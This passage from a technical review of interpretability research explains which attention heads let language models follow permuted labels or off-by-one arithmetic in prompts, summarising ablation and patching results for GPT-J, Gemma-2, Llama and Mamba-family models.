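| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J (6B) | permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J (6B) | correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

Removing GPT-J's late heads improves its score on permuted prompts by ten points, while removing its late MLPs improves it by almost nothing. GPT2-XL shows a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, does not improve without its late heads. The removal may start at too late a layer in that model, since Halawi and colleagues found that its predictions after layer 27 already beat its final ones on most datasets. For now, the evidence that late heads specifically are responsible comes mainly from GPT-J.

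Even there, switching off every head after layer 16 only shrinks the gap between correct and permuted prompts from 28 points to 17, so about 60% of it remains. This is expected given how the critical layer is defined, because half the gap has already opened by layer 14.

### Five heads that attend to the wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues looked for false induction heads among the attention heads in the late layers. When the question is about a beet, such a head attends to the labels of earlier inputs in the same class as the beet and makes the model more likely to output them.

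The *prefix-matching score* measures the attention part of this. Let $A^h(x, y_i)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from the question $x$ to the label $y_i$ of the $i$-th demonstration, let $c(x)$ be the true class of $x$, and let $K$ be the number of labels. Then

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)} A^h(x,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\neq c(x)} A^h(x,y_i)$$

Suppose a prompt labels tomato and garlic "sport", hockey and tennis "animal", and horse and goat "plant", and the model must then label "beet". One head gives 0.30 of its attention to the label after "tomato", 0.35 to the label after "garlic" and 0.10 in total to the other four labels. The rest goes to other tokens. Its score is 0.65 − 0.10/2 = 0.60. A second head gives 0.15 to each of the six labels. It gives labels more attention in total than the first head does, but its score is 0.30 − 0.60/2 = 0, because its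 attention doesn't depend on what the labelled words have in common with "beet".

The formula does not depend on the labels being wrong. If the same prompt had correct labels, the first head would presumably attend to "plant" after "tomato" and promote the right answer. "False" in the name describes the prompts in which Halawi and colleagues looked for these heads. They suggest that the heads are late in the model because the correctness of a demonstration is not encoded earlier, but a head could get a high score just by using the class of each input.

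In the three models for which they plot the scores, prefix matching was low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. This is only a correlation, so they zeroed the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1% of all its heads. The accuracy gap between correct and permuted prompts shrank by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets. They chose the heads using only the toy dataset, so the result also shows that the same heads matter across quite different classification tasks. Zeroing five random heads barely raised accuracy on permuted prompts and sometimes widened the gap. On a poem sentiment dataset, zeroing the chosen heads closed 31% of the gap, while zeroing random heads closed 5%.

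Removing the heads lowered accuracy on correct prompts by only 1.3 points on average, though by 6 on the hate-speech dataset Ethos. The heads may still be active on correct prompts despite this small average drop. When the labels are correct, the prior answer and the context answer are the same, so a model without a head that copies the context answer can still produce that answer from what it learned in training.

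The effect was less consistent with other misleading prompts. Zeroing the same heads closed 31% of the average gap when labels were random and 15% when half were correct. On SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, it widened the gap by 20% when half the labels were correct. These percentages can vary a lot when the original gap is small. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC with random labels, zeroing the chosen heads closed 116% of the gap, but zeroing random heads closed 47%.

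By the averages in the table above, removing all of GPT-J's late heads closes 40% of the gap for permuted labels, only slightly more than removing these five. The comparison is rough because the five-head figure is an average of percentages from separate datasets. On the toy dataset, though, zeroing more of the highest-scoring heads, up to 75, improved results further.

Halawi and colleagues then checked whether the heads promote the labels they attend to. They applied the logit lens to each head's output on the toy dataset and subtracted the logit of the correct label from that of the permuted label. The difference averaged 6.5 for the five heads, compared with −0.04 for a hundred random sets of five heads, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The heads clearly favour the permuted label, but 6.5 is not the amount that a head adds to the model's final logits. The method normalises each head's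 output on its own before decoding it, which discards its size relative to the rest of the residual stream.

### When the labels are nonsense

A false induction head needs earlier examples of the right class. In Liu's prompts with nonsense labels, class doesn't seem to matter. The labels came from five words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), and the models gave each word roughly 8 to 13% of the probability. When all eight labels were "foo", the models gave that word more than 92%.

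Copying a single token cannot explain why the probability spreads over the whole set, but an attention head can copy several. It adds up whatever it copies from all the positions it attends to, so one head that divides its attention among eight labels would promote all five words at once. The heads in GPT-J already combine several labels whenever a class has several demonstrations. Liu's conclusion that false induction heads cannot explain the spread therefore seems too quick. The nonsense labels do rule out a head with only one target, and Liu calls the finding consistent with a generalised induction mechanism.

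Liu's suggestion that the labels act as a list of permitted answers is also open to doubt. It rests partly on the tiny probability of "dog" in the nonsense prompts, which is poor evidence of suppression because "dog" can have a near-zero probability even without demonstrations. In a related test with four animals and no demonstrations, three models gave "dog" a probability of 0.2% or less, even though they ranked it above the other animals at least 80% of the time.

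The same test included prompts that used only the labels "cat", "bird" and "fish", followed by a description of a dog. If models chose only from the labels in the prompt, the probability of "dog" should have stayed near zero.

| Probability of "dog" | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Labels "cat", "bird" and "fish" only | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
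| All four labels, balanced | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |

Leaving "dog" out of the labels clearly lowers its probability compared with balanced prompts, yet Qwen3-8B still gives it 41%. Three animal names may be enough for the model to work out that the task is to name the animal, whereas it has nothing to generalise from when the labels are nonsense words. An example's position also matters, so whether a label appears in the prompt cannot be the only factor. In prompts where seven labels were "cat", a single correct "dog" example just before the question raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

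*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes *task recognition*, which is identifying the set of candidate labels, from *task learning*, which is working out which label goes with which text. The paper scores attention heads separately for each. Liu's nonsense prompts mostly concern the candidate set. The permuted prompts of Halawi and colleagues contain all the usual labels, so knowing the set is not enough for the model to call a beet a "sport". The model must also link the question to demonstrations of the same class, and a high prefix-matching score identifies heads that make this link.

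Liu also looked for the attention heads responsible for the failure in Pythia-1B, using prompts in which all eight labels were "cat". Replacing the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 at the last token with those from a balanced prompt raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431. The balanced prompt itself gave 0.443, so the patch recovered 98% of the difference. Patching four of the model's 128 heads recovered 88%.

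Patching restored "dog", but zeroing the heads that most directly favoured "cat" left "dog" near zero and also reduced accuracy on balanced prompts. Liu concludes that these heads promote labels in general and that other heads compensate for their loss. The results may also differ because a head's output on a balanced prompt contains evidence for "dog". Patching would then supply the right answer, while zeroing would only remove some of the support for the wrong one. The patching result shows that these heads can restore the answer, but not that they caused the failure.

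### Does the model know the right answer?

Halawi and colleagues first conjectured that a model given false demonstrations "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. Their layer-by-layer results partly fit this conjecture. The middle layers of GPT-J contain the prior answer in a form that the output matrix can decode. This is a stronger finding than a successful probe, because the model uses that same matrix to produce its answer.

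One of the study's controls replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the sentiment dataset SST-2. Training gives a model no reason to connect a good review with either letter, so there is no prior answer for the prompt to override. When the demonstrations were wrong, accuracy still fell in the later layers, but stopping early never did better than guessing, although it did with the original words. So the accuracy of the middle layers comes from what the label words mean, and the late layers add the prompt's labels whether or not there is a prior answer to displace.

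The incomplete recovery is a further problem. If the false labels had not affected the answer in the middle layers, removing the late heads should make permuted prompts nearly as good as correct ones, but in GPT-J a gap of 17 points remains. Zeroing the five false induction heads likewise leaves about 61% of the original gap. Halawi and colleagues say it is possible that they missed some of the responsible components or that zero ablation itself lowered accuracy, and they recommend mean ablation instead. The random-head control shows that zeroing heads does not help by itself, but it does not measure how much larger the recovery would be with a less disruptive method.

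Some of the late decline is unrelated to false labels. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when all the demonstrations were correct. The decline also depends on the prompt's wording. Of 15 formats for SST-2, accuracy with false demonstrations rose and then fell for ten, did not follow this pattern for four, and was poor with any labels for one. Without calibration, the early-layer accuracies were noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, although overthinking still appeared on most datasets. The gap opened at the depth where the label words began to receive more of the total probability under the logit lens. Before that depth, a "correct" prediction may only mean that the right label was the more likely of two improbable words.

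Liu reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B and interprets it as upper layers overwriting a correct answer. With eight "cat" labels, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly all dog descriptions in layers 9 to 11, and for none by layer 14. But accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% to 49%, which is chance level for two options. Liu's accuracy measure counts only dog descriptions, so it would be close to 100% if the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" in layers 9 to 11 regardless of the input, even if the model had recognised nothing. Liu's comparison of the two kinds of prompt shows that the labels change the later layers, but it doesn't rule out this bias.

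The model might even use the prior answer to reach the context answer. Ye and colleagues describe flipped labels as a task with two steps, finding the ordinary label and then swapping it. On that account, "plant" in the middle layers is an intermediate result on the way to "sport". A logit lens would show the same sequence of answers whether or not the model uses the first to reach the second. The evidence supports a modest version of the original conjecture, that late attention in some models adds the context answer on top of a prior answer that is already readable. None of these experiments tests whether the model ever treats the first answer as true.

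### Models that cannot look back

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size state that compresses the text so far. They update this state with each token and cannot look back at the label after "tomato" when a question asks about a beet. *Hybrid* models combine the two designs. Zamba2 puts an attention layer after every six Mamba2 layers, and Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer.

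*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compared seven such models and transformers, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 16 comprehension datasets with consistently flipped labels. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results across classes, from 0 to 100. With flipped labels, a higher score means the model followed the flipped rule better.

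| Model | Type | True labels, no demonstrations | Flipped labels, no demonstrations | Flipped labels, 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | transformer | 33.8 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | transformer | 27.7 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | transformer | 28.7 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B | hybrid | 32.9 | 34.6 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | hybrid | 34.5 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| Mamba-1.4B | state-space | 34.6 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
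| Mamba2-1.3B | state-space | 34.1 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

Every model improved with demonstrations, by between 5.5 points (Mamba2) and 9.2 points. But these gains are little evidence that the models can override a prior, because before seeing any demonstrations they already scored about as well on the flipped labels as on the true ones, or better. With 32 demonstrations, six of the seven models scored higher on flipped labels than they did on true labels with 32 correct demonstrations. The learned answer was evidently too weak on these tasks to interfere much with following the flipped labels.

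It is unknown how the state-space models learn the flipped rule without attention. The researchers searched for function vector heads by treating the parallel channels of a state-space layer as attention heads, but they did so only on the ordinary tasks, not the flipped ones. In the hybrids, the heads that mattered most were in the attention layers. Adding the extracted task vectors to Mamba2's activations had little effect, and the researchers suspect that Mamba2 learns from demonstrations by some other mechanism.

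## Off-by-one addition and the heads that infer a changed rule

The false induction heads in GPT-J can copy a wrong label because the prompt contains it, but in off-by-one prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", no demonstration contains the answer, 7. Ye and colleagues gave each of six models 100 such prompts, with up to 32 demonstrations and numbers from 0 to 999.

With more demonstrations, the models gave the ordinary sum less often, though some answers were neither the ordinary nor the altered sum. A single demonstration can be enough to produce the altered sum. In an example from a conference talk by Ye and colleagues, Llama-3 (8B) completes "1+1=3, 2+2=" with 5. Gemma-2 (9B) and Qwen-2.5 (7B), which split numbers into single digits, did worse with larger numbers, while the other four models were about equally accurate in every number range.

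Copying may still help when the prompt allows it. Gemma-2 and Mistral (7B) were more accurate when a demonstration had the same answer as the final sum. For example, "2+4" and "3+3" both ordinarily equal 6, so a head like the ones Halawi and colleagues found could attend to the demonstration "2+4=7" and copy the 7 as the answer to "3+3". Ye and colleagues infer that the two models rely more on copying than on inferring the rule, but say a firm conclusion would need a more rigorous analysis. That caution seems right, because both models also get sums right when no demonstration has the same answer.

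### Tracing the 7 backwards

Ye and colleagues looked for the source of the 7 in Gemma-2 (9B), which has 42 layers of 16 attention heads each. Using path patching, they replaced a head's output with its output on the matching ordinary prompt, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and measured how far the prediction moved from 7 back towards 6. To save computation, they used only numbers from 0 to 9 and four demonstrations. With four demonstrations, Gemma-2 gives the altered sum 33% of the time.

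If $F$ is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, their measure of a head's effect is

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{altered}}}{F_{\text{altered}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

This is the share of the effect that a patch restores, with a minus sign because the two terms in the denominator are swapped. A patch that restores half of the effect has an $r$ of −50%, and one that restores the full preference for 6 has an $r$ of −100%. The strongest head they discuss is H39.7 (head 7 in layer 39, counting from zero). Patching its route to the output gave an $r$ of −27%, so this head alone accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the two prompts.

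Ten heads each affected the output by more than 2% in either direction. Ye and colleagues sorted them by where they attend and named four *consolidation heads* and the other six *function induction heads*. They then patched the connections into the values of the function induction heads and found eight previous-token heads. Further patching revealed no other heads with a sizeable effect.

| Group in Gemma-2 | Attention in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" | What Ye and colleagues think it writes |
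|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (8, layers 29–38) | from the answers 3 and 5 to the "=" just before each | a record that the answer was unexpected |
| Function induction heads (6, layers 25–39) | from the last "=" to the answers 3 and 5 | the operation "add one" |
| Consolidation heads (4, layers 40–41) | from the last "=" to itself and to the start of the text | a final weighing of 6 against 7 |

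The proposed mechanism begins at the "=" in "1+1=", where the early layers compute 2 as a provisional answer. The next token is 3, and the previous-token heads write the discrepancy to the residual stream at that position. At the "=" in "3+3=", the provisional answer is 6. The function induction heads gather the discrepancies from the earlier answers and write "+1" at this last "=", and the consolidation heads finalize the output.

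The arrangement resembles ordinary induction, in which the previous-token head's output enters the induction head's *keys* and helps it find the right position. In off-by-one addition, the previous-token heads' output enters the function induction heads' *values* and affects what they read out. All the demonstrations follow the same rule, so a function induction head doesn't have to single out one answer and can use all of them.

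Something must still direct its attention to the answers. Comparing the two prompts is a poor way to find out what, because each answer follows an "=" in both. If a head marked the answers by recording that the previous token was "=", it would do so in both runs, so patching it would change nothing.

The traced route also has a gap. H25.13 is one of the six function induction heads, but all eight previous-token heads are in layer 29 or later. A head can't read the output of later layers, so H25.13 must get its information from somewhere else.

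### Removing six heads

With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 gave the altered sum on 86% of prompts. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those the same heads produced on the matching ordinary prompts. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

The replacement outputs might themselves favour the ordinary sum, so the test might do more than remove "+1". To check this, Ye and colleagues repeated it twice, once setting the heads' outputs to zero and once replacing them with their averages over 100 ordinary prompts. Both versions gave the same 0% and 100%. Gemma-2 therefore needs these six heads, fewer than 1% of its 672, for the altered sums but not for ordinary addition.

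Removing the false induction heads from GPT-J had a much smaller effect, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose the heads. Halawi and colleagues tested theirs on tasks they hadn't used to choose them, while Ye and colleagues used off-by-one addition for both. GPT-J's prior answers may also be less secure, since classifying a text is harder than adding two digits.

### How several heads add up to "+1"

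A head can be necessary for "+1" even if its output doesn't encode the operation. To find out what the function induction heads write, Ye and colleagues took their outputs on off-by-one prompts and added them to the residual stream on a prompt with no arithmetic, such as "2=2, 3=", where the natural continuation is 3. If a head's output encodes "+1", adding it should raise the logit of 4. They repeated this with every digit from 0 to 9 in place of the 3 and recorded the change in the logit of each possible answer. They also tested three weaker heads that had missed the 2% cutoff.

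None of the nine heads performs the whole operation. H39.7 promotes $x+1$, and H32.1 promotes every digit above $x$. Two of the weaker heads, H24.9 and H28.6, suppress $x$ and $x-1$ respectively. The affected digits shift with $x$, so these heads do not simply promote a fixed number.

The table shows how partial effects like these can combine when $x$ is 6. The directions of the effects match those of the four heads, but the sizes are invented.

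| Change in logit | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H39.7 promotes $x+1$ | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| H32.1 promotes digits above $x$ | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| H24.9 suppresses $x$ | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H28.6 suppresses $x-1$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −2 | +3 | +1 | +1 |

Suppose 6 starts 4 logits ahead of 7. Together, the four heads shift the difference by 5 logits in favor of 7, which puts 7 ahead by 1, although no head shifts it by more than 2. In the real model, the combined effect of all nine heads is also to add one.

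This experiment comes close to the transfer test needed to follow up Quirke's results. In a suitable control, with outputs taken from ordinary sums instead, the same heads together promoted $x$ and suppressed $x-1$. The shift towards $x+1$ therefore depends on the altered demonstrations and doesn't occur whenever these heads process addition. Ye and colleagues suggest that in ordinary sums the heads may sharpen or double-check the answer. The test is limited because the receiving prompt requires the model to repeat a digit rather than add, and because the results are changes in logits, which may not be large enough to change the answer.

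### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The 18 heads in the table of groups make up the proposed circuit. To measure its faithfulness, Ye and colleagues knocked out everything outside it and again took the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. The full model averages 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on altered ones. The circuit alone averages 0.56 on altered prompts, so it recovers

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = \frac{6.61}{8.43} = 78.4\%$$

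of the change. That is a high share, but the result is still positive. On average, then, the circuit alone gives 6 a higher logit than 7, while the full model does the opposite. It covers most of the distance between the two answers and stops just short of reversing them.

The circuit was evidently missing some heads, so Ye and colleagues added the remaining heads one at a time and found seven that each changed faithfulness by more than 1.5 percentage points. Including the six that raised it brought faithfulness to 89%, which corresponds to a logit difference of about −0.3, so the logit for 7 is now slightly higher. Adding the seventh lowered faithfulness to 82%. The 89% is somewhat inflated because the researchers selected the six heads for raising faithfulness.

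Of the six added heads, three attend to the earlier answers, as function induction heads do, one resembles a consolidation head, and two fit none of the three groups. One of those two, H40.0, attends to the current "=" on ordinary prompts but not on altered ones. Ye and colleagues think this difference probably weakens support for the ordinary sum.

The circuit only partly met the completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. In most comparisons the full model leaned slightly more towards 7 than the circuit did, as expected if heads outside the circuit also contribute to "+1". When the researchers removed all the function induction heads or all the previous-token heads, both the circuit and the model went back to favouring 6. The original 18 heads passed the minimality test, since removing each one changed the result by more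 than 2% once a suitable set of other heads was gone.

### Do previous-token heads register a mismatch?

When Ye and colleagues ablated the previous-token heads with 16 demonstrations in the prompt, Gemma-2 went back to ordinary addition almost completely, so these heads clearly matter. It is less clear whether they detect a difference between the answer the model predicted and the one in the prompt.

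To test this, Ye and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs at the altered answers and added them to a prompt like "2=2, 3=" at the second 2, the demonstrated answer. If the heads record "this answer is one too high", the model should then lean towards 4. The heads did promote $x+1$ overall, but they also promoted $x-1$, which the hypothesis does not predict. Three of the eight heads had effects so small that the researchers had to rescale them to make the pattern visible. They suspect that averaging lost information and that the new prompt was too different from the original task. Alternatively, the heads may record that an answer was off by one without fully recording the direction. That would fit the researchers' talk, where they word the message simply as "Something is weird at '='".

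At each position in a prompt, a transformer can use only the tokens up to that point, which limits what information the heads can get from the "=" before an answer. At the first "=", the model has processed only "1+1=", so its residual stream there is the same whether a 2 or a 3 comes next. A previous-token head can carry the predicted 2 forward from that position, but the prediction alone doesn't show whether the actual answer differs. That information has to come from how strongly the head attends, from the answer token itself, or from later demonstrations, where the residual stream at "=" already reflects earlier altered sums. The heads might therefore only supply the expected answer, while other components compare it with the actual one.

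The attention patterns, the connection into the function induction heads and the effect of ablation are experimental results. The mismatch is an interpretation that fits them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyze the matrices that determine what each head matches and copies, which would test this interpretation more directly.

### The last two layers and the missing MLPs

The four "consolidation heads" mostly opposed "+1" in measurements, although their name suggests that they help settle the answer. When Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to the digit-repeating prompt, three heads suppressed answers other than $x$ and one promoted them. Together, the four promoted $x$ and suppressed $x+1$. On "3+3=", this amounts to supporting 6 over 7 near the end of the model's computation.

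Ye and colleagues interpret this as a weighing of the two candidates, because the consolidation heads are in the last two layers, attend to little besides the current token and pull in both directions. They say they have a limited understanding of the heads' exact role and of why such heads emerge. Other work has also found heads that oppose a model's eventual answer. Gao and Gao found about two dozen in Qwen3-4B that push against the most recent label in the prompt. Removing them nearly tripled the model's margin for the right label but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. The consolidation heads might likewise limit a strong "+1" signal, but Ye and colleagues do not test this.

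The circuit also includes no MLP layers. Ye and colleagues found in early activation patching experiments that MLPs played a critical role at some positions, but left them for future work. They suggest that the function induction heads may supply "+1" as an instruction, which later attention and MLP layers then apply to the drafted 6. H39.7 leaves little room for this, because only the MLP in its own layer and two more layers come after it.

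Studies of other arithmetic tasks suggest that MLPs may play a role. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that, on ordinary sums, patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads restored more than 80% of the effect of patching all of them, and that many of these 20 heads had their largest effect on later MLPs. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a small transformer trained to add the values of variables. A head much like an induction head looks up the values and passes them to an MLP, which adds them. If Gemma-2 handles "+1" in the same way, the 18 heads explain how it finds the changed rule and how the rule reaches the last "=", but not how it turns 6 into 7.

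### Other models

Ye and colleagues repeated the search in three more models, each with 32 layers of 32 heads.

| Model | Consolidation heads | Function induction heads | Previous-token heads | Combined effect of function induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 4 | 6, layers 25–39 | 8 | adds one |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 7 | 3, layers 23–26 | 5 | adds one |
| Mistral-v0.1 (7B) | 2, weak | 7, layers 30–31 | 3 | close to adding one |
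| Llama-2 (7B) | 3 | 6, layers 29–31 | 7 | closer to adding two |

In all three models, ablating the function induction heads restored ordinary addition, and each head again contributed a different part of the effect. In Llama-3, for example, H26.2 promotes $x+1$ and sometimes $x+2$, while the other two heads promote both $x-1$ and $x+1$, and only the combination of the three favours $x+1$.

The consolidation heads replicated less well. Mistral has only two candidates, and the paper's main text doesn't include them in its count. Both have weak effects and also attend to tokens other than the current one. In Llama-2, one head is listed as both a consolidation head and a function induction head, and one previous-token head attends to the "=" in a neighbouring demonstration instead of the "=" just before the answer.

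Llama-2 is also the model whose heads drift towards "+2". Ye and colleagues suggest that its function induction heads may not have fully formed, which would explain why it gets only 6% of off-by-one sums right with numbers from 0 to 9. The drift is consistent with the low accuracy, but a circuit found in a model that so rarely does the task adds little evidence for the mechanism. Llama-3 is a much better test, because it is nearly always right with eight demonstrations, and they searched it using numbers up to 999.

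The researchers also tried to produce the behaviour from scratch by training a three-layer transformer on sums, each preceded by five demonstrations. Half of the training prompts used ordinary addition and half used off-by-one addition, so the model had to infer the rule from the demonstrations. Over five training runs, it averaged 54% on ordinary sums and 42% on off-by-one sums, about what it would get by guessing the rule. Adding layers or changing the mixture didn't help. When the researchers replaced off-by-one with off-by-two addition in the training data, the model often gave the answer in between. It got 76% of off-by-one sums right, although it had never trained on them, compared with 16% of ordinary sums and 11% of off-by-two sums. Seeing both rules in training is evidently not enough for a small model to learn to infer which one a prompt follows. It remains unknown what in the training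 of the larger models produces these heads.

### Two steps in one answer

Ye and colleagues describe flipped labels and off-by-one addition as the same kind of task. In both, the answer has the form

$$z = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ is what the model learned in training and $f$ is the change that the prompt introduces. For "3+3=", $g$ gives 6 and $f$ adds one. For news topics with permuted labels, $g$ might give "Business" and $f$ would turn this into "Sci/Tech". On this view, a model works out the ordinary answer first and then applies the change, and it infers only the change from the demonstrations.

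Logit lens results support that order for addition. With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2's predictions on altered and ordinary prompts remain similar until about layer 25 and then separate. On altered prompts, the lead of 6 over 7 drops sharply after layer 38, where H39.7 and H39.12 act. The ablations are also consistent with this order, since removing the function induction heads removes the second step and leaves the first intact.

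When $f$ is a permutation of labels, the model has to see the replacement for "Business" before it can copy the new label. In off-by-one addition, the model has to extend the change to a value that no demonstration covers. "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" show what happens to 2 and 4, but the question depends on what happens to 6. Ye and colleagues compare ordinary induction to inferring a constant, because the head outputs the same token whatever the input. They compare function induction to inferring $f(x)=x+1$.

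It is also less certain that flipped labels take two steps. In off-by-one addition, the model needs the ordinary sum to get the altered one. To call a beet "sport", it can recognise that a beet belongs with the tomato and the garlic and copy their shared label, without first producing "plant". The results of Gao and Gao fit this more direct method. Their prompts labelled sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar", so there was no ordinary answer to convert. In Qwen3-4B, middle-layer heads write each sentence's class into the residual stream at its label, and later heads use the class as a key to find matching demonstrations and copy their labels.

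When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, heads of the same types carried the part of the prediction that follows the demonstrations, while the part that follows the words' ordinary meaning came from outside the circuit. The ordinary label could then be a competitor that the copied label has to outweigh, rather than a step towards it. Under both accounts, the ordinary label should be readable in the middle layers. A researcher could test between them by changing that intermediate label, say from "plant" to "animal", without changing the model's representation of the beet. The final answer should change to whatever the prompt substitutes for "animal" if the model converts the ordinary label, but should still be "sport" if the model matches the beet to similar demonstrations.

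## Whether the same heads serve other changed rules

Removing six function induction heads from Gemma-2 (9B) stops the model from performing off-by-one addition but leaves ordinary addition intact. Ye and colleagues then tested whether the same heads matter when a prompt changes some other rule, using four tasks that each had an ordinary version and a changed one.

| Task | Ordinary version | Changed version | Demonstrations |
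|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | 3+3=6 | 3+3=8 | 16 |
| Multiple choice, answer moved one letter along | A | B | 16 |
| Caesar cipher, each letter moved two places | c → c | c → e | 16 |
| Base-8 addition | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 | 32 |

In each test, Ye and colleagues ran the changed prompt but replaced the six heads' outputs with those from the ordinary prompt. Accuracy on the changed rule fell substantially in all four tasks, and the ordinary answers returned, often at about the same rate as on ordinary prompts. The team had chosen the heads using only off-by-one addition, so these results can't be an artefact of choosing and testing heads on the same task.

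On the two tasks with letters, Gemma-2 kept some accuracy without the six heads, giving the shifted answer to 12% of the multiple-choice questions and 36% of the cipher prompts. Ye and colleagues also removed the three weaker heads that had missed their 2% cutoff, and both figures dropped to about zero. They suggest that these three heads may deal with letters more than with numbers.

### How far the transfer goes

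The multiple-choice task clearly conflicts with what the model learned. The questions come from six subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and Gemma-2 gets 90% of them right after five demonstrations. A question's topic doesn't predict its answer letter, so the model cannot find a similar question and copy its label, as the false induction heads in GPT-J can. It could still find demonstrations whose ordinary answer was the same letter and copy the letter given in its place. With 16 demonstrations and only four letters, that would usually work, so a good score doesn't prove that the model has inferred "next letter". This lookup would work less often on the cipher, because 16 demonstrations cover at most 16 of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters.

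The cipher, however, hardly conflicts with training, which creates a strong expectation about what follows "3+3=" but not about what follows "c →". The ordinary cipher prompt therefore has to show that each letter maps to itself, and the heads may carry that rule too. Copying their outputs from the ordinary prompt into the changed one could then add "repeat the letter" as well as remove the shift, which would exaggerate the effect. Ye and colleagues ruled out a similar problem in off-by-one addition by replacing the outputs with zeros and with averages, but those checks covered only that task.

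Ye and colleagues also repeated their digit-repeating test with outputs from prompts whose sums were off by −2, −1, 1 or 2, and found that the effects of H39.7, H39.12 and H25.13 changed with the offset. H25.13 mainly writes shifts of two in either direction, and when the shift is one, it helps by suppressing the unaltered number. But H32.1 and the weaker head H24.9 suppress the unaltered number whatever the offset. A head like that would help with almost any changed rule, since the ordinary answer is wrong under all of them. Part of the transfer may therefore come from a general push against the ordinary answer rather than a shared way of representing shifts.

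Gemma-2's abilities limit these tests. It manages the cipher only for shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. Addition with larger offsets is generally harder for it, although it does well at ±10. It may manage the shift of 13 partly because of training, since that shift is the well-known ROT13 cipher. Wherever the model had some success with a changed rule, ablating function induction heads reduced that success. But all the rules involve shifts, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism extends to every function.

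One proposed use of this research is to make a model more truthful by removing false induction heads or function induction heads. Ye and colleagues warn that this could also damage useful abilities, such as following a cipher.

### A shortcut in base-8 addition

Base 8 has only the digits 0 to 7, so a column carries when it reaches 8 instead of 10. For some sums this makes no difference. Ye and colleagues sorted two-digit sums into three cases and tested Gemma-2 on 100 prompts of each. The table shows an example of each case and how the model's answers differed from the base-10 answers.

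| | 60+16 | 13+35 | 25+16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the unit digits | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Base-10 answer | 76 | 48 | 41 |
| Base-8 answer | 76 | 50 | 43 |
| Digits that should change | none | both | unit digit |
| Model changed neither digit | 93 | 68 | 83 |
| Model changed only the unit digit | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Model changed only the left digit | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Model changed both digits | 0 | 16 | 0 |

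The last column accounts for 97 of its 100 prompts. Full adjustment succeeded in 16 cases when both digits had to change and in 14 when only the unit digit did.

For sums like 13+35 and 25+16, a simple way to get the base-8 answer is to add in base 10, then add 2 only if the unit digits total 8 or more. In 13+35, the unit digits total 8. Base 10 writes this as 8, while base 8 writes 0 and carries 1, so the written answer changes from 48 to 50. In 25+16, the unit digits total 11. Base 10 takes out 10 and leaves 1, while base 8 takes out 8 and leaves 3, so the written answer changes from 41 to 43.

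"Add 2" is the kind of shift that the function induction heads transmit, and when Ye and colleagues ablated the six heads, all 300 answers reverted to base 10. The model's few base-8 answers therefore seem to be adjusted base-10 sums. The model mostly lacks the condition for when to add 2. It changed the unit digit in 6 sums that needed no change and failed to change it in most of the sums that did. Ye and colleagues suggest that inferring when to add 2 is a further step, which may be beyond a model that can infer only one new step from its demonstrations.

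The condition is partly present, since the model changed at least one digit in 32 and 14 of the sums that required a change, compared with 7 of those that did not. The "+2" account also doesn't explain the 16 answers in which only the left digit changed. For 13+35, which is 48 in base 10, changing only the left digit would give 58, whereas adding 2 gives 50, the correct base-8 answer.

An overall accuracy score would hide most of this. Unit digits from 0 to 7 total less than 8 in 36 of the 64 possible pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, a model that ignored base 8 would get 56% of the sums right. At the success rates in the table, Gemma-2 would get about 59%.

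### Function vectors

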